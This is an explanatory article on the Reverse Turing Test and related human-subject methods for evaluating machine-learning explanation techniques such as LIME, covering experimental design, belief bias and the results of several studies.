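# The Reverse Turing Test for Interpretability Methods

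## What the Reverse Turing Test measures

The Reverse Turing Test is an experimental procedure for judging explanation methods, which produce human-readable accounts of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Gonzalez and Søgaard (2020) proposed the procedure in *The Reverse Turing Test for Evaluating Interpretability Methods on Unknown Tasks* and tried it on five language-processing tasks. Participants study a set of inputs and the model's outputs for them, sometimes with explanations and sometimes without. They then predict the model's outputs for new inputs. If they predict more accurately with the explanations than without, they have learned something about the model from the explanations.

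The test is needed because an explanation can look convincing and still leave its reader unable to predict what the model will do next. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warned that designers who tune explanations to please people may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but misleading. Lipton compared this to hiring and college admissions, where talk of a candidate's "leadership" or "originality" often covers for racial or gender discrimination. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, criticized the field's usual evaluations for relying largely on "you'll know it when you see it". They granted that this kind of judgement has some value as a first check. However, researchers cannot use it to determine whether two models that both look interpretable are equally so.

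Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, checked people's impressions of explanations against their ability to predict a model's behavior. Participants, who were undergraduates with at least one course in computer science or statistics, rated explanations from 1 to 7 for how well they showed the reasons for a model's output. They then predicted the model's output on an altered version of the input. On film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Hase and Bansal note that they did not rule out a link between ratings and understanding, and the interval is consistent with a modest one, but the result gives no reason to collect ratings in place of predictions.

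### Forward prediction

In forward prediction, a participant reads an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Suppose a sentiment classifier, which sorts reviews into positive and negative, receives the review "I was never bored, not even for a minute." The reviewer liked the film, so the dataset gives "positive" as the true label, the answer that counts as correct. The classifier outputs "negative", which is the model label. The participant scores only by answering "negative", even though the review is positive.

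People find it harder than it sounds to predict a model's answers, because they tend to give the answer they themselves think is correct, which psychologists call belief bias. If the model is nearly always right, they can score well this way without understanding anything about it. Their predictions fail when the model makes a mistake, because the correct answer is then not the one the model gives.

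An explanation method should be credited only with the accuracy it adds to what participants achieve without explanations. In Hase and Bansal's study, participants correctly predicted a film-review classifier's outputs about 63 percent of the time before seeing any explanations, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. They had learned that much from the examples, or from their own sense of how such a classifier behaves.

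Many papers call forward prediction "simulation", and call a model "simulatable" when people can do it well. Lipton's earlier definition of simulatability applied to the model alone, without an explanation method. It required that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation behind the output. A short decision tree meets this standard, but a very deep one may not, and Lipton argued that unwieldy trees and rule lists could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also noted that the standard is ambiguous for trees, because a tree can be enormous while any single prediction follows only one path through it. Researchers still use Lipton's criterion. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) relies on it to compare models, and caps the depth of standard decision trees so that a person can follow them.

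In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, a person receives an explanation and an input and must give the model's output "regardless of the true output". The person no longer has to follow the model's calculation, so the test can be used on large neural networks, which nobody could work through by hand. They classed this as "human-grounded" evaluation, in which real people do a simplified task. It costs less than an experiment in the model's intended setting, such as doctors making diagnoses, and unlike a mathematical proxy, it tests the explanation on people.

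They also described a companion exercise, in which a person sees an input, the output and an explanation, and states what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Hase and Bansal instead altered the input themselves and asked participants to predict the new output, which is easier to run on a large scale because nobody has to compose an edit. Most of the later work uses "counterfactual prediction" in this sense. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) recommends both forms as rigorous tests of faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches what the model does, and adds that they also capture much of an explanation's intelligibility. Because the tests combine these two properties, a low score alone doesn't show whether the explanation was false or was true but unreadable.

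### How LIME explains a text classification

Gonzalez and Søgaard examined one explanation method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed it to work on any classifier (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016). "Model-agnostic" means that LIME only has to run the model on chosen inputs and record the outputs, without access to the model's internals.

LIME makes many copies of the invented review above, removes a random selection of words from each, and runs the classifier on every copy. If the classifier gives the full review a probability of 0.80 for "negative", copies without "bored" might get about 0.35, while copies without "minute" stay close to 0.80. LIME then fits a linear model that gives each word a weight, so that the weights of the words left in a copy add up to roughly the classifier's probability for that copy. Copies that resemble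 the original review count more in the fit than copies with only two or three words left, because the aim is to describe how the classifier behaves on texts similar to this review.

In symbols, let x be the original review, z an altered copy, and z′ the same copy written as a row of ones and zeros that record which words are present. If f(z) is the classifier's output, LIME looks for the word weights w that minimise

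Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w·z′)²

where the sum runs over all the copies. The factor π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) is the measure of closeness. D is a distance between the two texts (Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance), and σ sets how fast the influence of remote copies fades. A further condition allows at most K words to have a weight other than zero. To satisfy it, Ribeiro and colleagues first pick K words with Lasso, a regression technique that forces most weights to zero, and then estimate the weights of those words by least squares. The reader sees the K words, usually as highlighting on the text.

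Here the top words might be "bored", "never" and "not". A participant could infer that the classifier adds up gloomy words and misses negation, and then predict "negative" for a new review such as "Nothing here disappoints." Forward prediction should detect this kind of learning.

Real explanations are messier, as an example from Hase and Bansal shows. Their classifier labelled the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights, which came to 1.04 with the linear model's baseline included, against −0.23 for "sucks". Participants had to predict the output for an altered version: "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." This version keeps "funny" and "moment" and replaces "sucks" with the similar "bothers", so the weights again point to "positive", which is correct. Of the six answers from people who had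 seen either LIME or a method that shows a similar known example, five were right, up from three before the explanations. Six answers are too few to judge LIME in general, but the example shows how a reader can use the weights to predict an output.

The other review, also labelled positive, was "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". LIME returned five words, all with weights below 0.04 in magnitude, and a baseline of 0.91. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the classifier switched to "negative". LIME's list included all three original words, but their weights were too small for any reader to have expected the switch. Across all explanation methods in the study, 7 of 13 answers were correct.

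Some of this trouble follows from LIME's design. Its linear model describes the classifier near one input, and Ribeiro and colleagues state that a good fit there does not imply a good fit elsewhere, so a participant who applies a lesson from one review to the next is extrapolating. If the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. A list of words can also express only what depends on particular words. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a similar limit for images, where no selection of image patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The counterpart in text is a classifier that relies on sentence length, where every word matters equally. Gonzalez and Søgaard deliberately included such a task.

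### The name, and a different test that resembles it

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine imitates a person. An interrogator exchanges written messages with both, and the machine succeeds if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which. Gonzalez and Søgaard's test reverses the roles and "evaluates a human's ability to mimic machine behaviour". The parallel is fairly loose, because the experimenter compares participants' predictions with the model's labels one by one, and participants don't have to fool an interrogator. The experimenter also uses the results to grade the explanation method rather than the participants. Gonzalez and Søgaard's addition to forward prediction was to combine a training phase with a hidden task, which participants must infer from examples, to reduce the influence of belief bias.

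The phrase "reverse Turing test" has other uses. It can mean a game in which a person tries to pass for a computer program in conversation. It has also meant CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Baird and Popat (2002) recount that in September 2000 Yahoo's chief scientist asked researchers at Carnegie Mellon University for an "easy to use reverse Turing test" that would do this. *Dual Turing Test* (2025) applies the phrase to algorithms that separate machine-written text from human-written text.

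The most important distinction is between the 2020 test and the one proposed in *A Turing Test for Transparency* (Biessmann and Treu, 2021). In the 2021 test, a person judges whether a human or an explanation method produced an explanation, and the explanation passes if people do no better than chance. Participants in the 2020 test do not make this judgment. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) uses a similar name, the inverted Turing Test, for a test in which both humans and GPT models act as interrogators. They judge whether a response came from a person or a machine, and they do not predict a model's outputs.

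Accurate judges mean that the explanation has failed in Biessmann and Treu's test, whereas accurate participants in Gonzalez and Søgaard's are evidence that the explanation method works, provided that people do worse without it. An explanation can easily succeed at one test and fail at the other. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguished newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. When they ran LIME on one of its predictions, the top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. A person explaining why a message is about atheism would not point to the word "Posting", so a judge would have little trouble recognising the explanation as a machine's. But someone who has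 seen the explanation has a good idea of how the classifier will label the next message that contains the word.

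## The protocol, from training examples to test predictions

Gonzalez and Søgaard define the test for a classifier f and an explanation function I, which annotates an input, usually by highlighting some of its words. In the training phase, a participant studies k pairs, each containing an input with its explanation, I(x), and the model label, f(x). In the test phase, the participant receives m new inputs, x₁ to xₘ, and predicts f(x₁) to f(xₘ). The experimenter times both phases and measures the accuracy of the predictions against the model labels, or their F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms.

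The function I may be empty, in which case participants see plain text. An experimenter compares explanation methods by changing I and keeping everything else the same.

The definition mentions no explanations for the test inputs, which suggests that participants see explanations only during training. But in Gonzalez and Søgaard's experiment, participants who trained with LIME also saw its highlights on the test items. Researchers disagree about whether a forward prediction test should allow explanations during testing.

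### One participant's session

Gonzalez and Søgaard first trained a classifier for each of five tasks and ran it on texts held back from training. They left the classifiers for sentiment and hate speech untuned so that their labels would often differ from the answers people would give. For each text, they computed a LIME explanation from 500 altered copies and kept the three most influential words.

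Each session runs in a web application and has 25 training items and 15 test items. Suppose a participant gets the sentiment task with LIME explanations. The instructions briefly describe the task and stress that she should imitate the model and set aside her own opinion of the text. (For three of the five tasks, participants got no description.) Her first item might be the review "I was never bored, not even for a minute", with "bored", "never" and "not" shaded grey. She has to guess the model's answer before she can look it up. She guesses "positive", but the model's answer is "negative".

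Because the participant guesses before seeing the model's answer, she finds out immediately when her idea of the model is wrong and can adjust it before the next item. After 25 rounds, the test begins. The screen looks almost the same, but she can no longer check the model's answer. Gonzalez and Søgaard withheld the answers so that participants would not keep training during the test.

LIME normally shows the probability that the model gave to each class and colours the highlighted words by the class they favour, so participants could have read the answer off the display. Gonzalez and Søgaard therefore removed the probabilities and the model's decision, and made the display grey, so that the shading showed only how much each word mattered.

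The grey version also lacks information that an ordinary user of LIME would have. The participant can see from the shading on "bored" that the word was important, but not whether it counted towards "positive" or "negative". She has to work that out from the corrections. Hase and Bansal gave their participants five words with positive or negative weights, the linear model's baseline, the sum of the weights and the predicted output. The two studies tested quite different displays under the name LIME, which may partly explain differences between their results.

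### The Latin square

People differ in how good they are at this, and some texts are harder than others. If one group used LIME on one set of texts and another group worked without it on a different set, nobody could tell whether a difference in accuracy came from LIME, the people or the texts. Gonzalez and Søgaard therefore used a Latin square, in which each item set appears exactly once in every row and every column.

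For each task, the researchers drew 120 texts at random, 75 for training and 45 for testing, and divided them into three sets of 25 training and 15 test items. They also divided the participants into three groups. Besides plain text and LIME, the experiment also had a control condition with random highlights, but the paper reports no results for it.

| | No explanation | LIME | Random highlights |
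|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
| Group 2 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 1 |
| Group 3 | Set 3 | Set 1 | Set 2 |

If the texts in Set 2 happen to be easy, scores rise for Group 1 with LIME, Group 2 without explanations and Group 3 with random highlights, so the advantage cancels out when the experimenter compares the column averages. An unusually able group also raises every column, because it contributes one set to each. These effects cancel as long as they simply add to the effect of the explanations. If LIME helped only on the texts in Set 2, for example, the averages would not show this.

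The square doesn't control for what participants carry over from one set to the next. Someone who works out a hidden task while reading plain text already knows it when the LIME set begins. Gonzalez and Søgaard write that they shuffled the training sessions at random. If they also shuffled the order of the conditions, this advantage would be spread evenly across them on average, but with few participants per group it could still be uneven.

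Thirty people took part, all with at least an undergraduate education and some knowledge of computer science and machine learning. They made 1,800 predictions in training and 1,200 in the test phase. The test predictions averaged 240 per task, divided among the conditions, and some test items had only two predictions in a given condition.

### Why participants need training

Participants need training on known tasks as well as hidden ones, because a person who has never seen the model's predictions can't know where they depart from common sense. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, ran a large forward prediction experiment without a training phase, and the results show how well people can predict a model without training and where they fail.

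Nguyen had crowdworkers read film reviews or newsgroup messages with 10 or 20 highlighted words and guess a neural network's output. Five workers judged each item, at three cents per judgement, for a total of 8,100 judgements on film reviews and 7,200 on newsgroup messages. The workers first took a quiz, and one in five of the items they then saw was a test question, usually followed by an explanation of the right answer. Nguyen took these questions from a different, simpler classifier and chose cases with an obvious answer, so workers could learn the rules of the exercise from them but little about the neural network.

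The workers still predicted the network's output well. On film reviews, their accuracy was 52.2 percent with random highlights, 79.8 percent with LIME using 500 altered copies of each review, and 85.1 percent with LIME using 5,000. It was 86.8 percent with word omission, which deletes one word at a time and measures how far the network's probability falls. Nguyen also replaced some of the ten highlighted words with random ones, and accuracy mostly fell as the share of random words rose. On positive reviews that the network had labelled correctly, it fell from 94.0 percent with no replacements to 73.6 percent with eight.

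Gonzalez and Søgaard ran LIME with 500 copies, which is a low setting. In Nguyen's data, deleting a film review's words in the order LIME ranked them changed the network's label after about 20 percent of the text was removed when LIME had used 500 copies, and after less than 7 percent when it had used 5,000. Those reviews were long, and shorter texts need fewer copies, so 500 may have been enough for Gonzalez and Søgaard.

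Gonzalez and Søgaard object that Nguyen's workers had to assume the model was nearly perfect and fall back on their own reading of the text. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) suggest that the workers probably relied exclusively on prior knowledge and beliefs. Nguyen's figures don't fit that stronger claim. When the network wrongly labelled positive reviews negative, workers shown ten random highlights predicted the error 35.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance, as one would expect from belief bias. Workers shown ten words chosen by omission predicted it 78.1 percent of the time. If workers had relied only on their own opinion of the film, they would have done equally badly with either set of highlights.

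More likely, the workers applied their own beliefs to the highlighted words. In one of Nguyen's examples, the network classified a disappointed review of a Steve Martin film as positive, and the explanation highlights "funniest" and "hilarious". Any English speaker can infer from these words that the network probably answered "positive", without having seen it label any other review.

This stops working when the network has learned something odd. In another review wrongly labelled positive, the highlighted words included "quentin" and "clint", which the network associated with praise because of the reviews in its training data. Most workers guessed wrong. A worker who had seen a few more reviews with these names, along with the network's answers, might have noticed the association. Training gives participants a chance to learn such associations, which they couldn't guess from the words' meanings.

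Gonzalez and Søgaard also ran a preliminary experiment to measure the benefit of training. A single participant predicted model labels without any training, then again after 25 training items, with about 20 test items in each condition. Accuracy on sentiment rose from 0.400 to 0.550, or from 8 to 11 correct answers out of 20. Accuracy on hate speech rose from 0.369 to 0.526, also about three more correct answers. Training had no consistent effect on speed. The time taken fell from 8 minutes 56 seconds to 7 minutes 21 seconds on the hate speech test, but rose from 6 minutes 24 seconds to 8 minutes 53 seconds on the sentiment test.

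Gonzalez and Søgaard call this "a very strong motivation" for a training phase, but it is weak evidence, much weaker than the argument for training. Even assuming independent answers, the standard error of each difference is about 16 percentage points, as large as the gains. The test items also differed between the two conditions, so the second batch may have been easier. The model had got all of these items wrong, so on a task with two answers, a participant could predict its answer every time by giving the opposite of the true label. If the training items were also all errors, as the description implies, the participant could have improved just by noticing that the model kept making mistakes.

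### Hase and Bansal's before-and-after test

Gonzalez and Søgaard built on a study by Hase and Bansal that already included training. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants study 16 examples with true labels and model labels but no explanations, then predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then study the same 16 examples with explanations and predict the outputs for the same new inputs again. The change in accuracy between the two rounds is the estimated effect of the explanations. Participants could not look back at the examples while predicting, and some said they found it hard to remember what they had learned.

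The counterfactual test has no separate learning stage. In the first round, participants see the true label and the model's output for the original input before they predict the output for the altered one. In the second round, they see the same items again, with an explanation of the model's output for the original input. The alteration changes the model's output in half the cases.

Hase and Bansal also balanced the forward test so that the model had mislabelled half of the items, so a participant who always gave the true label would score 50 percent. Gonzalez and Søgaard later balanced their test in the same way.

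The study had 32 students, some of whom took part twice, and collected 2,166 predictions. It used two datasets, the film reviews and a set of personal records from which a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Besides LIME, Hase and Bansal tested four methods:

- Anchor finds a rule, such as the presence of certain words, under which the model very probably gives the same output.
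- Decision Boundary edits the input step by step until the output changes, and shows the steps.
- Prototype is a classifier in its own right, which labels an input by its closest match among stored examples and shows that match.
- Composite combines the other four explanations.

The table gives the change in accuracy after participants saw explanations, in percentage points, with the margin of a 95 percent confidence interval. Each dataset column pools both kinds of test, and each test column pools both datasets.

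| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward prediction | Counterfactual prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

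Only two of the 20 results are statistically significant: LIME on income records and Prototype in counterfactual prediction. With 20 comparisons at the 5 percent level, chance would produce about one significant result on average even if no method worked, so neither finding is secure on its own. The intervals are also too wide to show that the other methods fail. On film reviews, the true effect of LIME could be a loss of 8 points or a gain of 10. Hase and Bansal ask readers to treat the results with caution. The table pools results, so it has no separate figure for LIME in forward prediction on text, the case closest to Gonzalez and Søgaard's experiment.

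By the second round, participants have had practice, since they have read the training examples twice and are answering test questions they have already thought about. They may also be tired. Hase and Bansal nevertheless argue that any improvement must come from the explanations because nothing else has changed. González and colleagues criticise the study for not randomising the order in which participants worked with and without explanations. A group that did both rounds without explanations would have shown how much practice and fatigue matter, but every participant got one of the five methods.

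### Explanations during the test phase

In their forward test, Hase and Bansal never showed participants an explanation for an input whose output they had to predict. Doshi-Velez and Kim had originally proposed showing one, but Hase and Bansal point out that this often makes the task trivial. For example, an ordinary LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, so participants need only copy the answer. Hase and Bansal name three earlier studies that used the same items for explanation and prediction.

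An explanation can still reveal the model's output after the probability is removed. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that highlights the first word of a text if the model's output is 0 and the second word if it is 1. Grey shading would not hide this code. A participant could learn it from a few corrected training items and then score 100 percent in the test without learning anything about how the model treats texts. The example is artificial, but Pruthi and colleagues note that genuine explanations can reveal the output too. Nguyen's workers probably benefited from this when they saw "hilarious" highlighted in a bad review.

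Pruthi and colleagues therefore allow explanations only in training. They compare this to university admissions. An applicant studies past applications and the committee's decisions, perhaps with comments explaining the decisions. If the comments are good, they help the applicant predict the committee's decisions on new applications, which have no comments yet. The value of the comments is how much they improve the accuracy of those predictions.

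González and colleagues, two of whom had devised the Reverse Turing Test, disagree. They think people cannot see enough examples in an experiment to learn to predict a model's behaviour unaided, unless the model is so accurate that its answers match their own. Participants who can't learn this fall back on belief bias, which the experimenter wants to avoid. González and colleagues also object that participants practise predicting with an explanation in view and then face a different task.

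Some evidence supports the worry about learning. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts during training and watch how the model's outputs and the explanations changed, which gave them more to learn from than Hase and Bansal's students had. Their predictions on unseen texts were still only slightly better than random guessing, and explanations did not improve those predictions, even for a linear model that weighs individual words. Pruthi and colleagues replaced the human participants with machine-learning models partly so that they could train them on thousands of examples, and they attribute the lack of significant differences in Hase and Bansal's study to its having only 16 or 32 items. But these results fit equally well with the possibility that there is little to learn from the explanations. If participants fail when explanations are absent from the test,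 the experimenter can't tell whether the explanations were useless or the training was too short.

In González and colleagues' own experiment, participants read a passage and a question, then marked the words they thought a question-answering model would give as its answer. They saw the model's real answer after each item. In the conditions with explanations, these were shown throughout. Participants' accuracy improved at around 15 examples with explanations, but stayed level or fell slightly without them. One of the models had learned to pick the first place in the passage where the last word of the question occurs. Participants correctly predicted its answers 16 percent of the time without explanations, and 58 and 69 percent of the time with highlights from two methods that trace how sensitive the output is to each word.

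These gains are large, but some of the improvement could come from leaks and some from a real grasp of the rule, and the scores don't separate the two. González and colleagues accept that an explanation in this task might simply highlight the answer, and they say this is easy to control for by limiting how much the explanation shows. They highlighted only ten words, but the model's answer can still be among them, and participants may have learned to look for it there.

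Later studies keep the basic format of training followed by testing but differ in design. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants complete 20 training trials with feedback on the AI's classification, then 20 test trials without feedback. *ConSim* (2025) describes a procedure in which human or language-model participants see explanations before the test, either as a general account of the model or alongside the training examples. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues follow this procedure in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) and never show explanations in the test phase.

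They found that explanations can also leak information during training, and withholding them from the test phase does not prevent this. When they replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0", the best-scoring explanation only gave the real name of the predicted class. It helped the language models that served as participants decode the labels, but it contained nothing about why the classifier had chosen them.

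Counterfactual prediction partly solves this problem. Participants can see an explanation, as González and colleagues want, but it is for the original input, so it doesn't directly reveal the output for the altered one. Prototype helped participants in this test but not in forward prediction. Hase and Bansal suggest that its explanations might be useful only when people see them next to the input.

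For forward prediction, an experimenter could address the disagreement directly by training two groups with the same explanations, then testing only one group with explanations. If the group tested without them did just as well, its members would have learned something lasting about the model. Gonzalez and Søgaard's participants had LIME's highlights in both training and testing or in neither, so a better score with LIME could reflect what people had learned about the classifier or what they inferred from the highlighted words during the test.

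## Hiding the task from participants

Gonzalez and Søgaard kept three of their five tasks secret so that participants could not answer from their own opinions. Psychologists have long studied the habit they were trying to suppress. González and colleagues illustrate belief bias with two short arguments:

- All birds are animals, and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly.
- All cats are animals, and no animals can fly, so no cats can fly.

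Both arguments are logically valid, because the conclusion follows if the premises are true. Yet people asked to judge only the logic reject the argument about birds more often. The arguments differ more clearly in their conclusions than in their premises. Everyone knows that cats don't fly and that birds do, and people use this knowledge instead of checking the reasoning. González and colleagues attribute the higher rejection rate to a less believable premise, but the absurd premise, that no animals can fly, occurs in both arguments.

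A common theory in psychology attributes belief bias to fast, intuitive thinking rather than slow, analytical thinking. Time pressure makes people rely on their beliefs more, and crowdworkers earn more per hour if they hurry. People also tend to reason more carefully about threatening or offensive material than about neutral text. González and colleagues expect belief bias to affect many language-processing experiments because they use neutral text, such as passages from Wikipedia.

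### How correct answers inflate a score

Suppose a sentiment classifier labels 90 out of 100 reviews correctly. A participant who ignores the explanations and judges each review correctly will predict 90 of the classifier's labels. An explanation method that helped her predict half of the classifier's mistakes would be impressive, but it could raise her score only from 90 to 95.

More generally, let a be the share of items that the model labels correctly. If a participant predicts a fraction c of the model's correct labels and a fraction e of its mistakes, then

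accuracy = a·c + (1 − a)·e

The fraction e is the more informative of the two, because nobody can predict a mistake just by knowing the right answer. But when a is close to 1, e hardly affects the score. With a = 0.5, a participant who always gives the correct answer scores 50 percent, and the same explanation method would raise her score to 75 percent.

Hase and Bansal, and later Gonzalez and Søgaard, balanced the model's correct and incorrect labels to remove the reward for answering from belief. Participants still have their beliefs, though. Someone who is sure that a review is positive may answer "positive" whatever the explanation shows, and the method then gets no credit for information she could have used.

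Gonzalez and Søgaard describe two related biases. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek support for what one already thinks and discount other evidence. It could lead a participant who has made up her mind about a text to disregard LIME's highlights. The curse of knowledge is the difficulty well-informed people have in seeing a problem as a less informed person would. Here the model is the less informed one, and a participant can't easily forget what a review means in order to imitate a classifier that gets it wrong. Gonzalez and Søgaard also mention anchoring, or relying too much on the first information one meets, as a reason a poor explanation might leave people worse off than no explanation.

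### Two announced tasks and three hidden ones

The two tasks that Gonzalez and Søgaard announced were sentiment analysis and the detection of hate speech in tweets. Most people have opinions about both. For the hidden tasks, they borrowed three from a set of ten that other researchers had designed to find out what linguistic information a computer's representation of a sentence contains. All three use sentences from books:

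- **Sentence length:** the classifier sorts sentences into six bins by number of words.
- **Subject number:** it decides whether the subject of the main clause is singular or plural.
- **Verb tense:** it decides whether the verb of the main clause is in the present or the past.

Participants had to work out how the labels related to the sentences. An invented example is "The dogs that the farmer owned were barking at the gate." Its main clause has a plural subject and a past-tense verb, and the whole sentence has eleven words. Someone who sees only this sentence and its label can't tell whether the label has to do with the dogs, the barking, the farmer or the length without more examples, and perhaps an explanation.

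The untuned classifiers for the announced tasks were small networks on top of ready-made text representations from the language model BERT. They reached 82 percent accuracy on sentiment and only 57 percent on hate speech. Gonzalez and Søgaard wanted the classifiers to make mistakes so that they could detect belief bias. When the model label and the true label are the same, a participant who gives that label may be imitating the model or stating her own view, and only examples where the labels differ can show which she is doing.

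The classifiers for the hidden tasks were more accurate, at 85 to 94 percent. Participants who don't know the question can't confuse their own answer with the model's, so an accurate classifier isn't a problem as long as the question stays hidden.

The announced and hidden tasks therefore differ in their texts and model quality, as well as in what participants knew. A cleaner test of the effect of hiding the task would use one task and one model, and describe the task to only half of the participants. Sentiment would be a poor choice of task, since most people would recognise it after a few reviews.

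### What a good hidden task needs

Participants should have no prior belief about the answer. They should also be able to find the rule from the training items, and the explanation method should be able to express that rule. Each of these conditions is easy enough to meet on its own.

In principle, 25 training items are plenty for a task with two answers. An irrelevant yes-or-no property that half of all sentences have has about a 1 in 34 million chance of matching all 25 labels, and about a 1 in 490 chance of matching at least 20. So a participant who thinks of the right rule can recognise it by checking it against the examples, even if the model makes an occasional mistake. But the rule is hard to think of, because few people look at a sentence and wonder whether its main subject is singular or plural. Sentence length may be easier to notice but harder to apply. With six bins there are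 only about four examples per bin, and a participant who knows that length matters still has to work out where each bin begins.

Balancing the model's correct and incorrect labels can make a hidden rule impossible to find. Suppose half of the past-tense sentences in the training items are labelled "past" and half "present", and the present-tense sentences are split the same way. Tense then has no relation to the labels, and a participant who guesses the task correctly will see labels that contradict her guess half the time. To do better than chance, she would have to learn what distinguishes the sentences that the model gets wrong. If the classifier is 94 percent accurate, these sentences may be few and unusual. Gonzalez and Søgaard mention balancing when discussing the known tasks but do not say whether they also balanced the hidden ones. If they did, participants had very little chance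 of learning the two grammatical tasks from the examples, with or without LIME.

LIME can express rules about tense and subject number by highlighting words. In the example sentence, "were" shows the tense, and "dogs" and "were" both show that the subject is plural. But LIME can't express a rule about sentence length, because highlighting three words can't show that a sentence has eleven. Gonzalez and Søgaard point out that length also matters in practical tasks, such as judging how readable a text is or identifying its author. Other methods that highlight input words have the same limitation. Influence functions, which trace a prediction back to the training examples behind it, might do better.

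A task that an explanation method cannot express is still useful as a control. If word highlights seemed to help people predict length bins, the experimenter would have good reason to look for a leak. But such a task can't show which of two highlighting methods is better.

It is hard to satisfy all of the requirements with one task. People usually find a rule in 25 examples only if they already have the concept, and someone who has the concept can often apply it without help. A participant who realises that the labels are about tense can identify the tense of the next sentence herself. Because the model is nearly always right, she would then score well on an ordinary sample of sentences without any explanation, which hiding the task was meant to prevent. A rule such as "the fourth word has more vowels than the seventh" would stop her from relying on her own judgement of the right answer,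 but hardly anyone would discover it.

A wrong guess about the task also lets a participant's prior beliefs influence her answers again. If she decides that the book sentences are another sentiment task, she may start to sort them by mood and ignore highlights that don't fit.

Explanations can also reveal the task. If LIME shades one verb after another, the participant may realise that the task is about verbs. Her score then rises because she has learned what the classifier is for, even though she may know nothing about how this classifier works. Poché and colleagues had a similar problem when an explanation helped language models by revealing the name of a class. An experimenter could check for this by asking every participant to state the rule after the test and reporting the scores of those who found it separately. Gonzalez and Søgaard collected comments on strategy, but only from participants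 who chose to give them.

If the rule is too hard, everyone scores near chance, so the scores can hardly differ between explanation methods. This floor effect is a serious possibility for the two grammatical tasks in 2020, where scores were near chance.

### Aliens, unnamed numbers and invented animals

Researchers can also keep participants' prior beliefs from affecting the results by inventing a subject nobody knows anything about. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) told participants that a machine-learning system had studied the food preferences of aliens. Each question gave some facts about an alien, a list of recommended ingredients, and the system's supposed reasoning as a set of rules. Under one rule, for example, the alien is sad on a rainy weekend, and under another, a sad alien should get vegetables and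 candy, or spices. Participants had to check whether the recommendation agreed with the rules. In a second version, the system prescribed invented medicines for the aliens' symptoms.

Narayanan and colleagues wrote the rules by hand, without a trained model, so that they could vary the length and complexity. The 600 participants were not predicting outputs. Greater complexity mostly slowed them down. Each extra line of rules added three to four seconds, and each newly defined concept added about eight seconds for recipes and five for medicines. The effects on accuracy were small and inconsistent.

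Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, repeated the experiment with forward and counterfactual prediction as well as checking. They recruited 900 people, but fewer than half passed the practice questions. A new concept now added about six seconds in both the food and the medicine versions. Counterfactual questions took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer than forward prediction, and participants got fewer of them right. No change to the rules had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues suspect this was because they had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules slowed their answers instead of causing more mistakes.

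Using aliens is a good way to keep out opinions about food and medicine, but these experiments measure something different from the Reverse Turing Test. Participants only had to apply a complete set of rules they could see. The rules were also true by construction, so the experiments could detect explanations that were hard to read but not ones that were misleading. Both studies also used a different alien for each question, partly to discourage participants from carrying over what they had learned, which they are supposed to do in the Reverse Turing Test. An experimenter could adapt the idea by training a real model on one alien's preferences and keeping that alien for the whole session.

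González and colleagues also credit the alien recipes and medicines to *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, by Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), but that study didn't involve aliens. It used artificial numerical data with inputs called "a", "b" and so on. Slack and colleagues gave 1,000 people complete models to work through by hand, with a diagram for decision trees and a worksheet of sums for the other models, and analysed the answers of 930.

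Participants gave the correct output for 77 percent of decision trees, 64 percent of logistic regressions and 60 percent of small neural networks, where guessing would give 50 percent. They then had to give the output after a small change to one input, without a fresh worksheet. Accuracy on neural networks fell to 54 percent, which was not significantly better than chance. Belief bias can't explain these errors, because people have no prior beliefs about whether a = −80 and b = 200 should produce a "yes". People can fail at forward prediction simply because the work is long and tedious, and hiding the task doesn't prevent that.

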